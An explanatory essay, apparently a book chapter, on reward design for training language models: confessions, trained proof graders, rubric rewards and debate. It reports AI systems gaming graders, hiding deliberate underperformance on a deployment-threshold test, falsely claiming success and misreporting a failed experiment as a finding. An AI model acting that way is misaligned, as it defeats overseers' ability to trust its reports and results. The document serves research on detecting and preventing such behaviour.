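*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two standard algorithms, one of them GRPO, in a maze game with an easily reached safe square. When reaching the safe square earned 0.4, both algorithms soon produced a program that went there every time. When it earned 0.1, one of the algorithms led the program to abandon the safe square almost entirely. GRPO learns nothing from identical results, so a program that gets the same result on every attempt stays stuck.

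Their solution changes what training maximizes, from the average reward to

(1 − h) log P(success) + h log(1 − P(error))

A success raises both terms, while giving up raises only the second. The logarithm of a small probability rises steeply as the probability grows, so rare successes strongly influence training and the model keeps trying.

Arora and colleagues applied this to language models that could answer a mathematics problem or write "I don't know". On AIME problems, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined at least 73% of the problems, and up to two-thirds of the answers it gave were right, compared with about a fifth before. This is a large improvement for a user who cannot check the answers. However, the training needed an answer key, and it taught the model to stop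 guessing but not to describe its work accurately.

OpenAI's "confessions" method rewards the task and the confession separately, which avoids the danger of the model giving up. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the model first does the task, then writes a confession listing what a good answer should have achieved and whether its answer achieved it. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the task, so a model that cheated loses nothing by admitting it.

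The judge can still be wrong, but an honest confession now has a good chance of being rewarded. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge should accept honest confessions more often than false ones, because an honest confession identifies the fault and the judge only has to verify it.

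In one experiment, OpenAI had the model write texts that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and deliberately scored them with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge detected a smaller share of its failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy still rose to nearly 100%.

Barak and colleagues then tested a newer version on several kinds of misconduct that the confession training had not covered. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that it had failed an objective as a result. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its confessions in those cases were already mostly accurate.

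Results got worse on one test in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

It is also unclear how much of the accuracy came from the confession reward. In an online discussion of the results, one researcher suspected that a model trained only on the original task might confess just as well, because learning to cheat may also make it better at recognizing cheating. The confessions team had not tested this but expected such a model to do much worse.

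In other experiments, models were trained to give honest self-reports. The training carried over to new situations, but only if it included cases where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. In one experiment, the average rate of honest reports across five new settings rose from 27% to 52%.

Rewards also cannot reinforce admissions of failure once a model has stopped making them. Feng and colleagues therefore tried to preserve a model's initial honesty by penalizing it for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. In the 7-billion-parameter models, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent failures fell from 21% to 2%. The smaller models also became more consistent, but they solved fewer problems.

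Confessions need no answer key, so developers can add them to almost any training task, including ones that no checker can grade. But they come after the misconduct and don't prevent it. Barak and colleagues also found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. An agent that believes its own mistaken write-up will repeat the mistake in its confession, and someone will have to rerun the work to find it.

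## Proofs in ordinary language graded by a trained model

Mathematicians write most proofs in prose, which no program can check line by line as Lean checks a formal proof. An answer key is little help, because many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer. Even when a problem has a final answer, a model can reach it by a bad argument. For example, a model asked for the smallest possible value of an expression might try a few cases, guess 12 and write a justification with a gap. If 12 is correct, it gets the full reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards for final answers encourage this, since guessing and then testing the guess gets more reward than giving up.

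In November 2025, DeepSeek published a model it had trained both to write proofs in ordinary language and to grade them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe that people can find faults in a proof without a correct one to compare it with, and they set out to teach a model to do the same.

### A grader and a check on the grader

DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal error got 0. The grader learned by reinforcement learning to read a problem and a proof, list the faults and give a score s′. If the expert's score was s, its reward was

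1 − |s′ − s|

A grader that gave 0 to a proof the expert had scored 0.5 therefore earned 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, so a grader could mark down a bad proof for a fault that wasn't there and still earn full reward. So DeepSeek had experts rate the grader's reports and trained a second model on those ratings. The second model checks whether each reported fault exists and justifies the score. DeepSeek multiplies the grader's reward by this model's rating, so the right score for an invented reason earns nothing. The second model's average rating of the reports' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the grader had been trained to raise that rating. The accuracy of the grader's scores did not fall.

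### Paying the proof writer for an accurate self-assessment

DeepSeek then used the grader to reward a proof writer. When DeepSeek asked the writer to produce a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the grader easily found faults. So part of the reward went to the assessment:

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 m (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives its own proof, and m is the second check's verdict on the written assessment. Suppose the proof has a fatal error and m is 1.

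| | Grader finds the error | Grader misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Writer says the proof is correct | 0 | 1 |
| Writer says the proof is wrong | 0.24 | 0.76 |

If the grader catches a fraction d of such errors, the false claim earns 1 − d on average and the admission earns 0.24d + 0.76(1 − d). The admission therefore earns more whenever d is above one half. If an admission earned a flat 0.24, d would have to be above 0.76. A flawed proof that gets past the grader still earns at least 0.76, as the right-hand column shows, so the writer gains by hiding its errors well. DeepSeek tries to discourage this with a bluff in its prompt: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

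### Labelling proofs without experts

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them. Training the grader required scored examples of these harder proofs, so DeepSeek automated the scoring. The grader reads each new proof many times. Whenever a reading reports a fault, a vote among several runs of the second check decides whether the fault is real. If the votes confirm enough of the readings that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no reported fault, it gets 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to an expert.

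In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

Repetition helps with faults that the grader detects only occasionally. If a single reading catches a fault 10% of the time, 64 independent readings have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. But if the grader cannot detect a kind of fault at all, it will pass the proof all 64 times. The proof is then labeled 1, which trains the next version of the grader to accept such arguments.

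### Olympiad results in prose

To solve hard problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before the first revision. It then rewrites the best proofs to fix the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passes all 64 checks. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs, and the results were comparable to those of other systems that worked in prose.

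| System | Contest | Result | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think | International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 35 of 42 points | IMO coordinators |
| Experimental OpenAI model | IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 points | Three former IMO medallists |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems | Experts, for DeepSeek |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems, and part of another | Experts, for DeepSeek |
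| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Putnam Competition 2024 | 118 of 120 points | Experts, for DeepSeek |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra system | IMO 2026 | 30 of 42 points | IMO graders |

All three IMO 2025 results were at gold-medal level. The best human score in the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, was 90. The expert marking of DeepSeek's proofs is much better evidence than DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, which its own grader scored. If the writer had mostly learned to fool the grader, the experts should have found many wrong proofs among those the grader had passed on every reading. They found those proofs correct, but the evidence covers only about 20 problems, and the 2024 problems had been public for about a year.

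Google and OpenAI disclosed much less about their training. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, mention new reinforcement learning techniques that use theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions, and general hints on IMO problems. In the announcement Willison quoted, OpenAI credits general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), OpenAI team member Sheryl Hsu says "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" contributed a lot. OpenAI's model declined to answer the sixth IMO problem, which it could not solve, and DeepSeek's model usually identified the real faults in its own failed proofs.

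In July 2026, AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at the IMO, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 also completed that year's contest, with other models auditing the proofs and three past medallists reviewing the audits. These results show how much AI systems have improved at writing proofs in ordinary language, but not which training rewards produced the improvement.

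The chip company NVIDIA scored lower and published its method. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two specialized versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. NVIDIA trained one to imitate about 415,000 examples, more than half of which were gradings of proofs generated by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It trained the other by reinforcement learning, using DeepSeek's reward design without the reward for self-assessment. The system still reached the gold-medal threshold, so that reward is not essential for writing good proofs, though it may affect honesty.

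### Whether a trained grader gives a verifiable reward

DeepSeek's grader doesn't count as an automatic check by the definitions used here, because it reads the proof and judges it, as a reward model does in RLHF. It can also be gamed in the same way. In one experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model replaced the answer key for school-level word problems. The scores it gave rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early, because the model being trained had learned to add stray brackets and web-page tags that the grader rewarded.

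But a judge is more dependable on a proof than on an explanation of opportunity cost, partly because experts mostly agree on whether a proof is right. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs, human judges marked fewer than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain. OpenAI's Alexander Wei gives this agreement as a reason for working on mathematics and contrasts it with poetry, where readers disagree more. A fault in a proof also has a location, so if a grader objects to line 14, someone else can read that line and test the objection. DeepSeek's second check depends on this.

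Some rewards lie between the two types. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a model judges only whether an answer, such as a complicated formula, is equivalent to a reference answer. The model still grades by reading, but each question has a definite answer that people supplied in advance. Three small models trained this way gained 10 to 18 percentage points on a new benchmark.

The results on prose proofs are therefore a problem for the strong claim about checkers. DeepSeek reached gold-medal level on proofs using a judge model that learned from experts' judgements. The method is closer to older proposals for scalable oversight, in which a person or model checks one specific criticism instead of a whole answer. It worked in a field where such criticisms are unusually easy to settle.

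### How often graders accept bad proofs

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared six general-purpose models with human graders on olympiad-level proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected, ranged from 76.6% for a small Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Balanced accuracy equals 1 − (p + n)/2, where p and n are the error rates used in Gupta and Joshi's survey, so the remaining training signal, 1 − p − n, is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. That leaves 53% of the signal for the Qwen model and 75% for Gemini, compared with about 90% for the rule-based answer checker in that survey.

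Graders do worse when somebody has planted the errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle faults into correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs, each graded from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance, and larger differences count more heavily. Two experts reached 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. Some models gave scores that were far too high, including Kimi-K2.5, which gave about two points too many on average with both aids.

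The mistakes follow recognizable patterns. Naik and colleagues found that some graders copied a false step word for word and then approved it, while others filled in a missing argument and credited the proof for it. One of their remedies is a prompt that makes use of the second tendency by asking the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. Twelve such prompts together caught 137 of 140 errors, while the strictest alone caught 108.

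A grader may also be less accurate on work that resembles its own. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader based on OpenAI's o3 that made serious mistakes on 28.9% of o3's solutions and on a smaller share of other models' solutions. DeepSeek's final system uses the same model to write proofs and grade them.

Graders can also be too harsh. In a university course described in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of solutions, but a model agreed with either group on only 63% to 67%. The model sometimes marked students down for using a different approach from the instructor's. A reward with that bias would teach a model to avoid new methods.

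NVIDIA tested several grading rules on 300 difficult proofs, and the results show a trade-off in making false positives rare. A jury of three models from other companies decided which proofs were right, so the measured rates also depend on the jury's judgement.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 readings by the general model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
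| All 8 by the reinforcement-learning version | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| All 8 by the imitation version | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| All 16 by both specialized versions (used at the IMO) | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 of those 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The strictest rule suits a search, because rejecting a correct proof only delays the result, while accepting a wrong one ends the search. Of six proofs at the IMO, it accepted only the four that later got full marks. It would be a poor yes-or-no training reward, because 1 − p − n is only about 18%, compared with 46% for the general model.

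All three versions of the model still gave one wrong proof full marks in each of their eight readings. The proof relied on an invalid claim that its columns could be rearranged by symmetry, and a simple counterexample refutes its conclusion. The outside jury caught that error, but both the jury and NVIDIA's graders gave too much credit to the two failed proofs, so they put the IMO total at about 32 points instead of 30.

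### Grading prose or translating it into Lean

A prose grader can start as soon as the model finishes writing. In 2025, Gemini worked from the original wording of the olympiad problems and finished within the contest's four and a half hours, without the expert translations and days of computation that AlphaProof had needed. Careful grading still takes a lot of computation, however. NVIDIA's system generated 2.3 billion tokens for six problems and used about 4,800 hours of processor time, including the time spent writing proofs.

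Translation has meanwhile become much easier. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026), a researcher with little programming experience, recounts how AI models translated two of his joint papers into Lean within a month in early 2026. The work was hard at first and the code very poor, but over the next nine months the work became much easier and the code much better. More than a dozen colleagues have since verified papers of their own. Taylor estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough to prepare him to check that the formal versions matched his papers.

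Lean cannot make that comparison, so a judge may have to help. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system in which a model acts as the final judge after Lean has accepted a proof. The model compares the prose solution with the formal one and rejects the result if the prose contains an argument that the formal proof leaves out. It can be wrong about whether the two match, but its mistakes cannot make an invalid formal proof valid. Translation is therefore safer for a theorem that other work will rely on. Prose grading is more useful in training, which needs quick verdicts on huge numbers of attempts and can tolerate some errors if they don't form a pattern.

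Neither method judges whether a theorem was worth proving, so a sound proof of a dull statement earns the same score as a sound proof of an important one. Olympiad committees choose problems they find interesting, so these systems never had to make that choice. DeepSeek's rubric rewards clearly demonstrated steps, which let a reader follow each line, but it gives no extra credit for making the main idea easy to see. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, reported that graders found most of Gemini's solutions easy to follow, but contestants get no points for that either.

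Taylor uses automatic translation to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct, but thinks people understand a theorem best when they formalize it carefully themselves, because they have to look for the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it.

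## Rubric grading of medical answers and other open-ended work

Experts mostly agree on whether a proof is right, but physicians often disagree about medical advice. A good reply to a worried parent has to be accurate, put the urgent point first and leave out anything that distracts from it. Many replies could do this, so no answer key can list them all. Since 2025, developers have tried to train models on such work with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge uses to score each answer.

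### From written criteria to a reward

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, and a language model decides whether an answer meets them.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training. A judge model marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and each criterion has a weight w. The reward is

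r = Σ w · c / Σ w

and GRPO does the rest, as it did for R1. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a key, and a program checks it, the formula reduces to ordinary RLVR. With criteria such as "explains the risks clearly", somebody has to read the answer.

GPT-4o, rather than physicians, wrote most of the training rubrics. It worked from reference answers to about 20,000 medical questions and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question. In a smaller comparison, the team trained models on some HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

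| What determined the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

In this comparison, the rubrics guided a single overall rating, which worked better in the main experiments than adding up fixed weights. Expert knowledge evidently helped, but a model could extract it from a good reference answer about as well as people could write it down as criteria.

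In the main experiments, the best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on overall ratings. However, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. That effect is harder to credit for the smaller relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

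Physicians would not be perfect graders either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time, mostly over borderline answers, and HealthBench's model grader agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, so writing clearer cases might reduce disagreement a little.

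Random disagreement of this kind may do little harm in training, but a mistake the judge keeps repeating or a gap in the rubric is more dangerous.

### An answer that meets every criterion

Suppose a parent tells a model that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. A fever at this age needs urgent medical attention. A physician writes four grading criteria whose weights total 20, and the model produces two answers.

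| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Explains that the fever could mean a serious infection | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Asks how the parent measured the temperature | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Reward** | | **13/20 = 0.65** | **20/20 = 1** |

The short answer tells the parent to take the baby to hospital now and explains why. The long answer includes the same advice among two pages of other information, but also suggests giving the baby aspirin before leaving. Aspirin can cause a rare and dangerous illness in children. No criterion mentions medicines, so a judge that applies the rubric correctly gives the long answer full marks, and training makes such answers more likely.

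A judge can also apply the rubric wrongly. An answer that tells the parent to get urgent care only if the fever lasts until tomorrow fails the first criterion and should score at most 12/20 = 0.6. A judge that checks only whether the answer mentions urgent care could give it a score as high as 1.

Negative criteria can reduce the first problem. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support decisions about hospital patients, uses criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. It adds up the points for the criteria an answer meets, divides by the total positive points available and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the physician added "recommends a medicine that is unsafe for infants" at −10, the long answer would score (20 − 10)/20 = 0.5, less than the short one.

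But a physician has to foresee a mistake to write a criterion that penalizes it. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the negative criteria from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models are bad at predicting which errors another model will make.

### Reward hacking with weak and strong judges

Both problems occurred in the experiments reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

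Every 25 training steps, the team measured the share, by weight, of the criteria newly marked as met by the judge that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge did best on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Its training reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would not have known when to stop. Gunjal and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study, had used the same judge.

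The team sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state, much as some proof graders fill in missing arguments. In the rest, it accepted a related but different claim. GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge, made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but it still made all three types, in nearly the same proportions.

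A better judge did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, a panel of models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by about one point, but conciseness fell by 2.9, relevance by 1.1 and factual correctness by 0.85.

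The trained answers were longer and contained more false claims. The rubrics encouraged this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The link between the weights and the false claims is only a correlation, and the study did not test whether rebalancing the weights would help. HealthBench's physician-written criteria put 22.5% of their weight on being correct or leaving something out, so they might cause less damage.

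Models also made the final comparison, and no physicians checked it. Still, the same models reversed their preference when the rubric was removed, so the result does not depend on one judge being stricter than another. Each setup had only one training run, but the problem with the weak judge also appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to be an accident of a single run.

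One of several proposed remedies comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who show the model the rubric while it writes answers, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so developers could use it instead of a second judge to decide when to stop training.

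*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. This would not help with problems the rubric never covered, such as the aspirin. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides an environment for testing such remedies. Its judge has known biases planted in it, so researchers can identify when a model starts to exploit them.

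### Reference answers as rewards

Some open-ended questions have a definite answer that can be worded in many ways. *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions from subjects such as medicine, law and economics, with expert-written answers. Only 45.4% of these answers were short enough to check easily with simple rules. The team trained a small model to judge whether a response matched the expert's answer, and used its verdicts as the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward beat open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters by up to 8 percentage points.

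Judges find this comparison much easier than grading from scratch. Two unrelated models agreed almost perfectly on which answers matched. But the method cannot reward a good answer that the expert did not think of.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use a reference answer without any checker or judge. The model writes out its reasoning z for a question x. A program then replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer y* and calculates how probable the model finds it. That probability is the reward:

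r = π(y* | x, z)

Suppose the model gives the reference answer 70% of the time after a particular piece of reasoning. An exact-match checker would give that reasoning a reward of 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 on the rest. The new method gives it 0.7 every time, which is the same average reward with less random variation.

On MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subject areas, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for one trained with a judge model. For two smaller models, the two methods produced nearly equal results. The training used only answers shorter than seven tokens, and the method seems unlikely to work for long medical advice. Even if the model gave each word of a 200-word reply a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole reply would be less than one in a billion.

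### Reasoning judges and critics

A judge that reasons before scoring can work without a reference answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a judge trained to compare several answers. The researchers first trained it by RLVR on judging tasks with known results, then used its comparisons to train other models. The paper reports that training with this judge worked better than training with an ordinary reward model or rule-based checks, including on instructions with no reference answer.

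In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used the small judges to train other models. Models trained with judges that did not reason soon learned to exploit them, even when the judges had rubrics. Models trained with reasoning judges got high scores from both the small judges and the larger one, which looked like real improvement.

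When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned a way to deceive judges that also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. Using it, a small Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark and ranked above several much stronger models. So adding a second, stronger judge is not always enough to detect reward hacking. This result also weakens the case for relying on a panel of models.

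A model's criticism can be more reliable if something outside the model confirms it. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a text and another, the critic, to name one likely fault in it. An external check then decides whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. As the critic improves, the writer has to avoid any fault the critic might find, without anyone having to list all possible faults in advance.

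For short biographies, the check used Wikipedia. The 8-billion-parameter writer scored 0.889 for factual accuracy, against 0.867 for a method that checked every claim, and used 5.7 times fewer checks. In the feverish baby example, a critic could point out the aspirin, and a drug reference could confirm the danger. But no reference work can settle whether two pages of information would distract a parent from the urgent advice. Debate also depends on finding specific faults, and it leaves such questions to a judge.

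Developers can also build a game around a task so that a program can score it. 机器之心's *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, describes SpyRL, in which several copies of a model summarize a document or write a story. One copy, the spy, gets its material with important parts missing. The others vote on who the spy is based on the finished texts, and a program checks their votes against the spy's actual identity. A copy that gets fewer votes earns a higher reward, so each learns to write more complete and coherent texts.

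Ten doctoral students judged the creative writing without knowing which model had produced it. In one set of tasks, they preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 80% of the time. Their judgments are better evidence than another model's opinion. However, the game rewards text that doesn't seem to lack information, so it might not penalize a false belief that all the copies share.

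### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

Developers would need these methods less if training on mathematics and code also improved a model's medical advice. Training on mathematics does help with some other tasks. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that training on problems whose answers are formulas and matrices improved four models' results on GPQA-Diamond by 12% to 25%. But that test also has definite answers, so the result is weak evidence about advice that needs judgement.

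In June 2026, Toby Ord argued that skills that cannot be checked automatically follow a lower curve than those that can. Anthropic holds that all the skills it tracks are rising together. These views are partly compatible, because two curves can rise together while one stays below the other, but they would clearly conflict if the gap kept growing. Anthropic can track only skills that somebody has found a way to measure, which may leave out the ones that improve most slowly.

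Progress is uneven even among checkable skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks, but 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. In the first round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria for human employees. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work.

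The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed too few tokens for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. The code presumably ran without errors, so the experiment might have passed a test suite.

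In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were about level on Epoch's general benchmark index. Evidently, models that perform equally well on benchmarks, most of which a program can grade, can still differ on open-ended work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, a bias that would matter if they served as judges in training.

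The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation and graphic design, which no program can grade properly, so human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and count the projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

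| Date | Best agent | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at the index's release | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first two figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the third from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. If all 240 projects counted, the best agent's successes rose from about six to 99 in 13 months. Agents can improve quickly at work that people must judge, at least when the work comes with a brief and ends in a product that a client can inspect.

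The index and Epoch's test are hard to compare because they count success differently. An agent that meets 82% of the criteria on every task may still complete no task acceptably. A modest improvement could then turn many failures into successes, so the share of accepted projects would rise much faster than the quality of the work.

Neither test shows why the models improved. Fable 5.2 might have carried over skills from mathematics and code, or Anthropic might have trained it on similar projects with rubrics or human ratings. A stronger base model could also explain the gain. The Center for AI Safety used better software around the models for its 2026 results, so some of the increase up to that point may have come from the software.

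Researchers could separate these causes by training two copies of the same base model, one only on checkable tasks and the other on open-ended work as well. Experts could then compare the two copies' answers to new medical questions without knowing which copy wrote each one. They should judge the advice as a whole, since a rubric might again give full marks to the aspirin.

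## Debate and amplification as training methods

A rubric can penalize only the faults its author foresaw, so advice to give a feverish baby aspirin earned full marks. Debate rewards a second model for finding faults in each new answer. Amplification combines answers to easier questions to supervise a model's answer to a hard one. Researchers at OpenAI described both methods in 2018.

### How a debate works

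*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game between two models, Alice and Bob. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and the models improve through self-play, much as AlphaZero did.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Alaska was a bad answer. Her safest opening is therefore the destination she can defend against every objection.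 After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

A full comparison of the destinations would cover beaches, prices, weather and much else. The debate follows a single line of argument, which the two sides choose because each expects to win on it, so it can settle a question that the judge could never work through alone.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the count, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two parts must be wrong, and Bob points to the second. She splits that range in turn, and Bob again picks the false half. After seven splits, Alice must claim that a single number, such as 99, is prime, and the judge refutes her by dividing it by 3. The judge checks only seven additions and one number. For the primes up to a trillion, about 40 splits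 would be enough.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present it as a hypothesis to test, not a theorem.

### What a limited judge can decide

"AI Safety via Debate" proves a theorem about an idealized version of the game in which a program, H, replaces the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its work grows only moderately with the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If one model supplies a solution for H to check, such as a completed Sudoku, the class grows to NP. Training against a checker belongs at the NP level.

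A second model that can object adds another level. Alice now needs a statement x₀ that H accepts whatever reply x₁ Bob gives. With more turns, the answer to question q is yes if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

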